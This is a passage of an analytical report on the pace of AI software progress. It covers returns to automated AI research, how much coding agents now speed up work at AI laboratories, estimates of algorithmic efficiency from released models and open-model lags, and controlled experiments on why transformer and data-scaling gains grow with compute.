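The choice of tasks also affects the estimate. When METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to about 131, though the estimate for the whole period barely changed. AI systems may also have begun to speed up research, which the model excludes by assumption.

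None of this tests the central prediction, because compute growth hasn't slowed. If the ratio of time horizon growth to compute growth has settled at a higher level, halving compute growth would still halve time horizon growth, though from a higher initial rate.

### When automated research accelerates

If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, more efficient software lets those chips run more AI researchers, so research effort rises in proportion to A. Replacing E with this effort in the second equation makes the growth rate of A proportional to A raised to the power k − β. The growth rate then rises over time if k is greater than β and falls if k is smaller.

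Economists call the ratio k/β the returns to research, often written r. It is the number of times software efficiency eventually doubles when research effort doubles once. If r is above 1, software progress keeps accelerating, while if r is below 1, an initial burst of progress fades. With β = 1 and r = 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 13% less time than the one before, and after ten doublings progress is four times as fast as at the start. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 23% longer than the one before, and after ten doublings progress is an eighth as fast as at the start.

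In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort. They take both to be about threefold a year, which puts r at the threshold of 1.

Since AI does only part of the research today, they also need to know how much software progress raises AI capabilities, and how much those capabilities raise research effort. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points. Using this in the equation, they find that progress would accelerate by itself if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15%.

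Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model from 2026, scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9% a point, compounded, though Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated their gain.

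A feedback loop below the threshold can still add a great deal to software progress. At 9% a point, each doubling of the other research inputs would eventually produce 2.3 doublings of software efficiency instead of one. But the loop only amplifies growth in people and chips, so software progress would slow if those inputs stopped growing.

The conclusion depends heavily on r. The same paper lists an estimate by Ho that software efficiency improves tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort still grew threefold, r is about 2.1, the threshold drops to roughly 7% and the observed 9% exceeds it. But r may also be lower than 1, because OpenAI says that the share of its research compute running coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, and research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the latest points are probably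 worth more than the earliest.

AI may also speed up only some parts of research. If a training run divides its compute equally between two processes and AI eliminates the compute needed for one of them, the run still needs half its original compute. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts that stall when the parts AI can't improve become the bottleneck.

In one experiment, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to human labour fell much more slowly, with each 1% gain in speed costing an estimated $2,500.

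### Algorithms that need scale and research that is hard to divide

Phil Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, is one of the authors of that paper, which also considers what happens if better algorithms work only in large training runs. The usual model makes capability depend on A × T, where T is training compute. The paper compares this with an extreme alternative:

capability = min(A, T) × T

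If A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 adds nothing, because T is now the smaller number. If T then doubles to 200, capability rises to 40,000, because the larger run also uses algorithms that researchers had already found.

If software stayed ahead of compute in this way, capability would grow with the square of compute. At Nesov's slower rate, that is 1.96-fold a year, almost the same as in the pessimistic extreme above, but for a different reason. Human or AI researchers would keep finding better methods but lack the compute to use them, so a larger r wouldn't help.

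Controlled experiments suggest that many past improvements worked better at larger scale. But researchers may have found such methods because they were looking for them. A laboratory with rapidly growing compute has little reason to study what works best in small runs, but it would have a strong reason to if that growth stopped, as university groups with few chips already do. Projections based on past improvements may therefore overstate how much software progress would slow.

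*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. A second identical factory doubles the output of goods, but a second team that writes the same paper as the first adds almost nothing to knowledge. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work, run the parts at the same time and combine the results.

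Some steps also have to wait for others. A robot factory can't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers it hires, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably in several rounds. Similarly, more chips allow more AI training runs side by side but don't shorten a run whose later calculations depend on earlier ones. AI researchers may also think too much alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

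In Trammell's model, effective research effort is the smaller of raw effort and the amount that current tools, such as software for managing teams of AI agents, can coordinate. If these tools improve at least as fast as raw effort grows, r still determines the outcome. If they improve more slowly than raw effort grows but faster than the technology under study improves, progress still accelerates, but later. If they improve only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

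Even this last outcome might make up for slower hardware. Software progress that runs permanently about 1.85 times as fast would sustain AI progress without an explosion. Trammell says researchers have barely studied how quickly coordination improves, so there is no good estimate of which case applies.

### How much AI now helps researchers

AI companies now use their own models heavily. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was doubling roughly every month. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of agent work a day, and that agents across the research organization ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday.

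These are measures of input. To gauge output, Epoch AI studied OpenAI's public repository for Codex, its coding agent. Three language models estimated how long an experienced engineer without AI would need for each of 7,524 accepted changes, and Epoch AI added up the estimates for 41 core contributors. In the second quarter of 2026, they produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on 8% of the days they contributed, up from 2% a year earlier.

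The 2% figure is based on only 101 days of work. The next quarter's figure, based on 422 days, was 0.7%, so the increase may be larger than the headline figure. But the estimates are an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have written less code or chosen simpler designs.

Anthropic's figures are similarly hard to interpret. Its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. METR (2026) shows that AI could have produced such a rise either by greatly reducing the effort needed to write code, if extra code is worth little, or by reducing it somewhat, if extra code is worth more.

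Research also involves more than code. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote, and that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, but researchers also had much more compute, so the increase doesn't show how much the agents contributed.

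METR staff measured progress more directly during eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the results. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from all developers reduced the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

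Outsiders can't check that guess properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if capabilities progress has doubled in pace while compute growth hasn't changed, software progress must have sped up by more than a factor of two, perhaps 2.5 to 3. This is because capabilities depend on training compute as well as software. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the measurement and its cause. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must have increased by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Because improvements get harder to find, the increase in labour today may be about 10 times.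 Anthropic staff informally estimate it at about 12.

If software progress is really two to three times as fast, that exceeds the 1.85-fold speedup needed to cancel Nesov's slowdown. But this acceleration happened while Anthropic's compute was still growing quickly, so it is unclear whether it would last without that growth.

### Can more research labour replace experiments?

Laboratories devote most of their research compute to experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. If AI researchers could choose experiments better, or learn more from small ones, a laboratory might make the same progress with fewer chips. But if every new idea needs a large test, additional researchers would mostly wait for compute.

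Economists use a parameter, ρ, to measure how easily one input substitutes for another. The table uses the standard formula, with labour and compute weighted equally, to show how much research speeds up when labour increases and compute stays fixed. The speedup varies greatly with ρ.

| Substitution between labour and compute | 10× labour | 100× labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (ρ = 0) | 3.2× | 10× | No limit |
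| Somewhat weak (ρ = −0.2) | 2.8× | 6× | 32× |
| Very weak (ρ = −1) | 1.8× | 2× | 2× |

Forethought uses the middle value to illustrate the sceptics' argument. On that argument, even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold.

Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that Anthropic's experience rules out the strongest bottlenecks, because progress roughly doubled when labour accelerated and compute did not. Comparing that experience with the table is less conclusive, because the first two rows are almost the same at ten times the labour and differ greatly only with much more labour than Anthropic has had. Cotra's tenfold estimate can't separate them either, since it assumes ρ = 0. Davidson thinks compute could still become a bottleneck later, especially if new algorithms need larger training runs.

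Even a speedup at the 32-fold limit wouldn't last long on fixed chips. If r is 1 and each doubling of software efficiency makes further progress half as fast, five doublings would bring progress back to its original pace. Software would improve 32-fold in under a year, which would normally take about three years, and progress would then fall below its original pace.

AI researchers also need chips to run on, and those chips can't run experiments at the same time. OpenAI's restrictions on its Astra model in August 2026 suggest that spare compute is scarce. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models for RL work fell by 59%, but researchers used more chips for other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as agents remove other limits.

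The version of the Whitfill model that includes researchers gives a rough estimate of how much research labour would be needed to offset slower compute growth. It assumes moderate substitution and gives labour about two-thirds of the weight in research. If compute growth fell from 3.55-fold to 1.4-fold a year, effective research labour would have to grow about 11-fold a year to keep time horizons growing at their old rate. OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year. The tenfold gain from AI that Cotra estimated for Anthropic would cover about one year of the required growth, and the laboratory would need a gain nearly as large the next year.

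## Estimates of software progress from released language models

Growth models need an estimate of the speed of software progress, and most such estimates come from records of released language models. The records must include each model's training compute, capability and release date. Researchers use these data to calculate a yearly rate in two main ways.

The simpler method tracks the least compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If that falls from 10²⁴ operations one year to 10²³ the next, software has improved tenfold. This method requires few assumptions, but only a handful of models land near any given score, so one odd pair can distort the result. In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 244 million-fold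 a year, so the more likely explanation is that xAI used its compute inefficiently.

The alternative is to fit a statistical model to all the releases at once. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, works with a simplified version:

ln(error) = constant − β × ln(D) − g × t

Here D is the amount of training data and t is the year. β measures how much the error falls with more data, and g measures how much it falls each year for other reasons. Dividing g by β gives the growth in data that would have reduced the error as much as a year of better software did. This method uses every model in the record, but its accuracy depends on the assumed formula.

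### The eight-month halving time and Whitfill's objection

The usual starting point is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues fitted a fuller version of this formula to 231 models. According to Epoch AI's summary, the compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency a year.

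Later work often gives the total as a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, which corresponds to a halving time of about nine months. This figure is less precise than it sounds because it depends heavily on the halving time. Over the same eleven years, a halving time of 14 months would give a gain of about 700-fold, and one of 5 months would give about 90 million-fold.

Despite this fast rate, the study attributed only 5–40% of the improvement in performance to new algorithms, and 60–95% to more compute and data. The share due to algorithms fell after about 2018, when compute began to grow faster. The transformer was equivalent to almost two years of average algorithmic progress. The Chinchilla scaling laws, which corrected the balance between model size and training data, were equivalent to 8 to 16 months.

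Whitfill objects that the formula assumes every developer has equally good software in any given year. In practice some developers have better methods than others, and they choose how much compute and data to use partly based on how good their methods are. If the best developers also use the most data, the formula counts some of the gains from their methods as gains from data, and so underestimates software progress. But better methods may let a developer lead the market with less data. If that is the usual pattern, the formula overestimates software progress.

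Whitfill simulated both cases with the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study. The true rate of progress in the simulation was 45% a year. The formula gave 16.5% when the correlation between data and the quality of a developer's methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much developers differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

Some evidence suggests that the 2024 estimate is too high. In controlled experiments, which keep the method fixed, β is about 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in the 2024 study. Because the rate of progress is calculated by dividing by β, the study may have overstated it about ninefold, in which case an eight-month halving time would become six years. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the two values could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 study attributes the difference to the scale of the models in its data, but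 Ho, the study's lead author, calls the objection potentially devastating.

### Why later estimates run from threefold to sixtyfold

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, reduced the problem by measuring the effect of compute separately. They first put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same approach. They then assumed that

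capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the software. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within Meta's Llama families, since each family shares one training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e raised to 0.297/0.168, or about 6 a year.

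The estimate of k is weak because only three families had enough data, with four models in each. The first two Llama families imply gains of about 5-fold and 4-fold a year, but Llama 3.1 implies 20-fold. Across all three, the estimates range from no improvement to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain why Llama 3.1 was different. They also had too little data to test their assumption that a software improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale.

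Their results suggest that progress would continue at a little over half its former pace if training runs stopped growing. The capability of the leading models rose by 0.55 units a year, and better software alone would have added about 0.3. The range for software alone is 0.1 to 0.5 units, so the pace could be anywhere from about a fifth to nine-tenths of what it was. This holds only if software would have improved just as fast without the growth in compute.

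Tracking the least compute needed to reach a fixed score gives the highest estimates. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found a weighted average of 60-fold a year across capability levels and a median of 16-fold. His overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2- to 200-fold. These figures measure catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. Distillation can reduce that compute quickly, so Ho and colleagues removed distilled models from their data. A commenter on Scher's work thought the result too high even for catch-up.

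In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used benchmark scores and prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to study the cost of running models, not training them. Among the models with the best performance for their price, the cost of a given score on science and mathematics tests fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Some of that fall came from competition and better chips. To remove the effect of competition, they looked only at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these, so sellers can't charge much above cost. After they divided out the fall in hardware prices, a gain of about threefold a year remained.

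That threefold gain is sometimes quoted alongside the estimates for training, but the two can move in opposite directions. A developer can make a model cheaper to run by making it smaller and training it for longer, which takes more training compute. Developers have done a lot of this. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that recent open models use about 20 times as much data per parameter as the Chinchilla laws recommend. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the leading models rose 3- to 18-fold a year. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, performance improved only about half as fast when they held the cost of running the test fixed.

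| Source | What it measures | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining compute for a given prediction error | 2.8× | 1.8–5.3× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running open models at a given score | 3× | – |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Training compute for a given time horizon | 3.5× | 2–37× |
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute for a given capability | 6× | 1–50× |
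| MIRI | Least training compute at a fixed score | 16× (median) | 2–200× around a guess of 20× |

After reviewing most of this evidence in February 2026, Ho guessed that software progress was about 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2- to 50-fold. The estimate covers all training, including the stages after pretraining, and Ho presented it as a rough guess that could easily change. Several methods give fast rates, and Ho doubts this is a coincidence. But the methods rely on similar records and share many weaknesses, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

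Ho also found a tenfold yearly gain hard to reconcile with the fairly similar designs of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The two models came out almost six years apart, so that rate implies a millionfold improvement in efficiency. He thinks better data and scale-dependent improvements both explain part of the discrepancy.

The largest omission from these estimates is training after pretraining. The 2024 study measured how well models predict text, so it missed most of what reasoning training adds. Studies that use benchmark scores capture that improvement, but developers publish little about how much compute they use for this training. If that compute is missing from the data, these studies count the whole improvement as software progress.

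The width of Ho's range matters for the slowdown Nesov projected. If software progress doesn't depend on compute, effective compute would keep growing at 53% of its old pace with a twofold yearly gain from software, 74% with a tenfold gain and 82% with a 50-fold gain. The rate also affects whether automated research could accelerate itself. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) simulated this with fixed compute and human labour. Progress kept accelerating in 85% of the simulations with the fastest fifth of efficiency gains and in none of those with the slowest fifth. Tadepalli found that existing estimates of this rate disagreed by an order of magnitude.

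### Developers with a tenth of the compute

Comparing developers in the same year avoids some of these problems. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If compute determines capability, companies that spend so much less should be far behind.

How far a follower trails the leader in time depends on the speed of software progress. Suppose the follower has a tenth of the leader's training compute and uses the same methods. If compute grows 3.55-fold a year and software improves threefold a year, the leader had the follower's present effective compute about a year ago. If software improves tenfold a year, the lag is about eight months. A shorter lag than the calculation predicts would mean that the follower gets more out of its compute than the leader does.

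The measured lag is often shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high as a given open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

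Epoch AI found that open models lagged closed ones by four months, averaged over every day from January to late May 2026, compared with three months for the period from 2023 to October 2025. Its test favors open models because an open model counts as having caught up unless the closed model is significantly better. Requiring the open model to score higher increases the lag to six months. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

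How far open models appear to lag depends heavily on the choice of test. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that when Moonshot launched the model in October 2026, it scored 55 on one index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 53. Raschka used a different index from the same firm, on which Kimi only matched Fable 5.1. That month, Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged by six to seven months in cybersecurity.

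The lag is also longer on tests that developers can't see in advance. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were 4–6 months behind on public benchmarks but 8–10 months behind on private ones. Their developers may be tuning them more closely to the public tests. A tenfold difference in compute would by itself produce a lag of about 8–10 months, so open models seem to have little or no efficiency advantage on private tests.

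Scores with an upper limit can also make trailing models look closer to the leader than they are. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that the gap on any such score eventually shrinks to zero, even if the leader's compute keeps growing exponentially faster, because both models approach 100%. On a measure without a limit, such as the time horizon, the gap can persist or grow. A narrowing gap on an ordinary benchmark is therefore poor evidence that software has replaced compute.

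### Innovation, distillation and uncounted compute

A four-month lag, as on public benchmarks, would still need explaining, because the growth rates above imply that a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute uses it three to five times as efficiently. Individual models show compute savings at least that large. In Epoch AI's data, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scores 142.2 on the ECI, almost the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 142.0. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out three months earlier, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took eight times as much compute.

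The savings could come from better ideas. DeepSeek invented a form of attention that needs less memory, and a company short of chips has good reason to try risky methods that might save compute. But in *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Ho doubts that such companies innovate faster overall. Companies with more compute can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google.

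*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) supports a similar view. It attributes differences in performance to scale, advances that all developers share, and each developer's own techniques. Scale was the main reason the best models outperformed the rest. Below the frontier, shared advances and private techniques contributed about equally to making smaller models more efficient. The contribution of private techniques also supports Whitfill's premise that developers differ in the quality of their software.

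Followers can also copy leaders' methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, and several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But leaders copy followers too, especially when the followers publish their models. A follower also needs time to work out the method and then perhaps three months to train a model, while the leader keeps making progress.

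Distillation favours followers more clearly, because they can train on the outputs of a model they could not afford to build. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller Qwen models, those models needed several times less pretraining compute to reach a given score on GPQA-Diamond, and orders of magnitude less on a mathematics benchmark. The savings are probably smaller across a broad range of tasks, and they shrink if the distilled model is too small. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA-Diamond, while its distilled models scored 62.1% with 32 billion parameters and 33.8% with 1.5 billion.

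Ho concludes that distillation probably narrows a tenfold compute gap several-fold but doesn't close it. The four-month lag implies an advantage of about that size, so distillation could account for most of the advantage. It probably doesn't account for all of it, because training a model to reason across many kinds of task usually also requires large-scale RL.

If distillation is the main reason, much of the apparent efficiency comes from leaving out the teacher's training, as with DistilBERT. The follower's total also leaves out experiments, failed runs and synthetic data generation, which make up most of what developers spend on R&D compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much of that spending went to the final runs that produced each company's models.

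| Company | Spending on research and development compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

A company that copies what works should be able to skip many experiments and use a larger share of its compute for final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic says MiniMax also collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude models to train on. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's falls to about 12% without its video models. The figures suggest that followers still do a lot of their own research, though three companies are too few to be sure. The figures also measure spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the gap between the two is probably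 smaller when measured in operations.

This affects every estimate that relies on final training runs. Suppose a company spends 10% of its research compute on final runs, then doubles its experiments and keeps the final runs the same size. Its total research compute rises by 90%, but the compute used for final runs doesn't change, so the estimate counts any improvement in the model as software progress. The measured gain may be real, in the sense that a final run needs less compute than before to reach the same performance, but finding it took a lot of extra hardware.

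### Fast progress with nearly flat training compute

DeepSeek's models are the closest example of software progress without larger training runs. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train and that DeepSeek-V3.2, released eleven months later, took 4.2 × 10²⁴. The ECI score rose from 133.1 to 146.5. If doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points, as Cunningham and colleagues found, this rise equals an eightfold increase in effective compute. The larger training run accounts for a factor of 1.3, which leaves a factor of about six for software.

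About two-thirds of the score increase came in the first five months, as DeepSeek added reasoning training. Between R1's May version and V3.2, the implied gain from software was a little under twofold in half a year, or roughly 3.3-fold a year. The scores are uncertain enough that the true figure could be quite different, but the gains in both periods fit the usual estimate of several-fold a year.

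Leading companies have also improved their models without larger final training runs. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on training a smaller model further after pretraining. So the record of released models is fairly strong evidence that the compute needed for a given capability has been falling quickly, though no one can say whether the rate is 3-fold or 10-fold.

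These cases don't show that software would keep improving if compute stopped growing everywhere. The compute for DeepSeek's final training runs barely grew, but DeepSeek could study reasoning models that OpenAI had developed with far more compute. The size of DeepSeek's own experiments also isn't public. OpenAI's total compute was growing about fourfold a year when it trained GPT-5. If the leaders' compute stopped growing too, followers would still catch up for a while, but they would then have fewer new methods to copy and no stronger models to distil.

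Better statistics on the same models can't show whether software progress depends on compute, because compute and software rose together. The data would look the same either way unless compute growth changed.

Whitfill suggests looking for events that changed how much compute developers had without changing the quality of their methods. Export controls on chips to China are not a clear example, because a shortage of chips also gives companies more reason to look for efficient methods and to distil American models. Without a suitable event, Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers assign the compute or the algorithm themselves.

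## Controlled experiments on which training improvements save compute

In a controlled experiment, researchers train the models themselves and change one thing at a time, so differences between companies can't distort the comparison. The most detailed experiment of this kind on language models is in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the study of inference prices. They tried to identify which algorithms had produced the estimated 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, and concluded that most of it appears only in large training runs.

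### Small changes that add up to less than their product

Gundlach and colleagues started with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, about 1/400 the size of GPT-2. They replaced one component at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss, the usual measure of how badly a model predicts text.

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing signals before each layer's calculation instead of after it | 1.87× |
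| AdamW optimizer instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17× |
| Different schedules for the learning rate | under 1.05× |

They then reversed four of these choices together to approximate the 2017 transformer. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would need 3.55 times less compute, but it needed only 1.33 times less. They found the same pattern when comparing the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the older recurrent design that reads text one token at a time. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9.

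Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did originally. When developers have chosen components to work together, replacing one hurts performance more than replacing them all. The size of the overlap is uncertain because comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves raises the 1.33 figure to 2.7 and lowers the 7.9 figure to 5.9. With either method, multiplying the gains from separate papers will probably overestimate total progress.

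Some improvements were too hard to test in small models, so the paper uses rough estimates of their compute savings from earlier research: 2x for mixture-of-experts designs, 3x for better data and 1.6x for better tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Even with these included, the total gain in small models is only about 76x. The 22,000x gain the paper tries to explain is nearly 300 times larger.

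### Why a steeper scaling law makes the gain grow

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing gains by training LSTMs and transformers of various sizes, up to 29 million parameters. They subtracted 1.9 from each loss, their estimate of the part no model can remove because text is never fully predictable. They then fitted a power law to the rest, the reducible loss.

Suppose the old method's reducible loss is a × C^(−α) and the new method's is b × C^(−β), where C is training compute. Let C′ be the compute with which the new method matches the old one:

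a × C^(−α) = b × C′^(−β)

Solving for C′ gives

C′ = (b/a)^(1/β) × C^(α/β)

The compute-equivalent gain is C divided by C′:

gain = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If the two scaling laws are equally steep (α = β), the last exponent is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method's law is steeper, the exponent is positive and the gain grows with compute as long as both power laws hold.

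The paper's values are a = 39.7 and α = 0.067 for the LSTM, and b = 74.9 and β = 0.089 for the older transformer. The gain is then about 0.0008 × C^0.25, where C is the LSTM's compute, so every tenfold increase in C multiplies the gain by about 1.8.

| LSTM's training compute (FLOP) | Transformer's compute for the same loss (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 7× |
| 10¹⁸ | 4.4 × 10¹⁶ | 22× |
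| 10²⁰ | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 70× |
| 10²² | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ | 220× |
| 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²² | 1,400× |

The last row uses the paper's figure for the compute of a notable model in 2023. An LSTM would need almost as much compute as GPT-4 to match that transformer. Only the first row lies within the range of the LSTM experiments.

The newer components made little difference to the slope. The modern transformer's exponent is 0.093, and Gundlach and colleagues treat the difference from 0.089 as negligible, so the gain from all the changes since 2017 becomes a constant factor of about 1.3. But small differences matter over such a long extrapolation. Extending the modern transformer's own fit to 1.3 × 10²² operations gives a gain over the LSTM of about 3,600 times, which is 2.6 times the figure in the table.

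Other studies give some support to the first part of the extrapolation. The paper estimates that the transformer's gain was about 77-fold for 2017 training runs, and the 2024 study of released models estimated 60-fold. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* estimates 20- to 50-fold from the translation results in the original transformer paper, where a model trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations did at least as well as an earlier one that used 7.7 × 10¹⁹. Nobody has trained LSTMs at 2023 scale, so the larger gains have no similar check.

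### How to divide compute between model size and data

The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divide compute between model size and data, with no new architecture. A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more, because training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. Under their rule, ten times the compute means 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the data.

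In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. Their work is known as Chinchilla, after the model they trained to test it. Later researchers traced Kaplan's error to the use of small models, parameters left out of the count, and a poorly chosen warm-up period at the start of training.

For 1.3 × 10²² operations, the formulas in Gundlach and colleagues' paper give two very different models:

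| Rule | Parameters | Training tokens | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 50 billion | 43 billion | 0.53 |
| Chinchilla | 6 billion | 370 billion | 0.43 |

In one comparison, a developer following the Chinchilla rule could match a model trained under Kaplan's rule with 3.7 times less compute. The saving grows from about 1.2 times at 10²⁰ operations to 7 times at 10²³, because Kaplan's rule leaves larger models increasingly short of data. These figures assume that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that this is unknown for many models.

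### How much of the 22,000-fold gain this explains

Replacing the LSTM with a transformer that follows Kaplan's rule improves compute efficiency 352-fold at the compute levels of 2023. Correcting the balance between model size and data multiplies that gain by 3.7, and all the other changes, including mixture of experts, multiply it by 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, compared with 2.8-fold a year in the 2024 study. Because these gains multiply, the paper measures each one's share on a logarithmic scale. The first two changes, whose gains depend on scale, make up 88% of the total, including 72% from the switch to transformers.

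Better data, tokenizers and many small innovations might explain the remaining factor of 6.5, but so might an error in the extrapolation. If the difference between the LSTM's exponent and the transformer's were up to 25% smaller or larger, and the fit still matched the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations, the total would be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Gundlach and colleagues also changed their estimate, giving 6,930 for the same period in the version of the paper for a 2026 machine-learning conference. The projection of 21,400 that Forethought discussed came from an earlier version, which extended the trend to the larger training runs of 2025.

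Ho calls the extrapolation heroic in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The experiments reach about 10¹⁸ operations, and less than 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, but the original version extrapolated the results to about 10²³. The dependence on scale might change at larger scales. Developers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers, and comparable effort might have improved large LSTMs. The finding that scale-dependent changes dominate is more robust than the estimated total, since it holds for every variation in exponents tested in the paper.

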